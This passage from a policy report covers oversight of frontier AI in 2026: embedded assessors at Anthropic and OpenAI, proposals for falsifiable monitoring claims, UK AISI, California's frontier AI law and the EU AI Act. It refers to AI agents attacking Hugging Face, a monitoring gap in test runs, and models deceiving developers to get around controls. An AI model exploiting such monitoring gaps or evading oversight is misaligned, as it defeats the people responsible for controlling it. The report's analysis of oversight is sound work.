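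Embedded assessors are meant to give outsiders steadier access. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, although it can require narrow redactions. It compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks, which is somewhat generous to the arrangement because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can ask its examiners to leave.

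In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The scope matters because it can exclude whole topics, as in the Hugging Face investigation, which left out safeguards and training.

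Apollo Research has proposed specific claims about monitoring that embedded assessors could verify. A claim is most useful if an assessor could find it false. For example, a company might claim that a monitor reads every run in which an agent can use tools, including test runs. An assessor inside OpenAI in early July could have checked this claim and discovered the exception before the agents reached Hugging Face. By contrast, an assessor asked whether monitoring was "robust" might have looked at the coding agents, where coverage was good, and said yes.

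UK AISI, a government body, tests models but can't compel companies to share them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that relying on companies' goodwill puts its access at risk. In October, UK AISI began working with developers on best practice for building frontier models, partly because risks now appear during development. It says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't trying to impose requirements, but the results could later inform formal standards.

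California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send summaries of their risk assessments for internal use to the state, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

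What the duty to follow a framework requires depends on what the company writes in it. Nathan Calvin, the critic whose list Mowshowitz reproduces, says Anthropic's framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends the approach as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, the state has little to enforce on that point. The law also defines critical incidents narrowly. It counts a developer's loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify.

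The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties mainly apply to models that companies place on the European market, and the Act's preamble largely exempts models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, since a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so rules that take effect at release might never have covered it.
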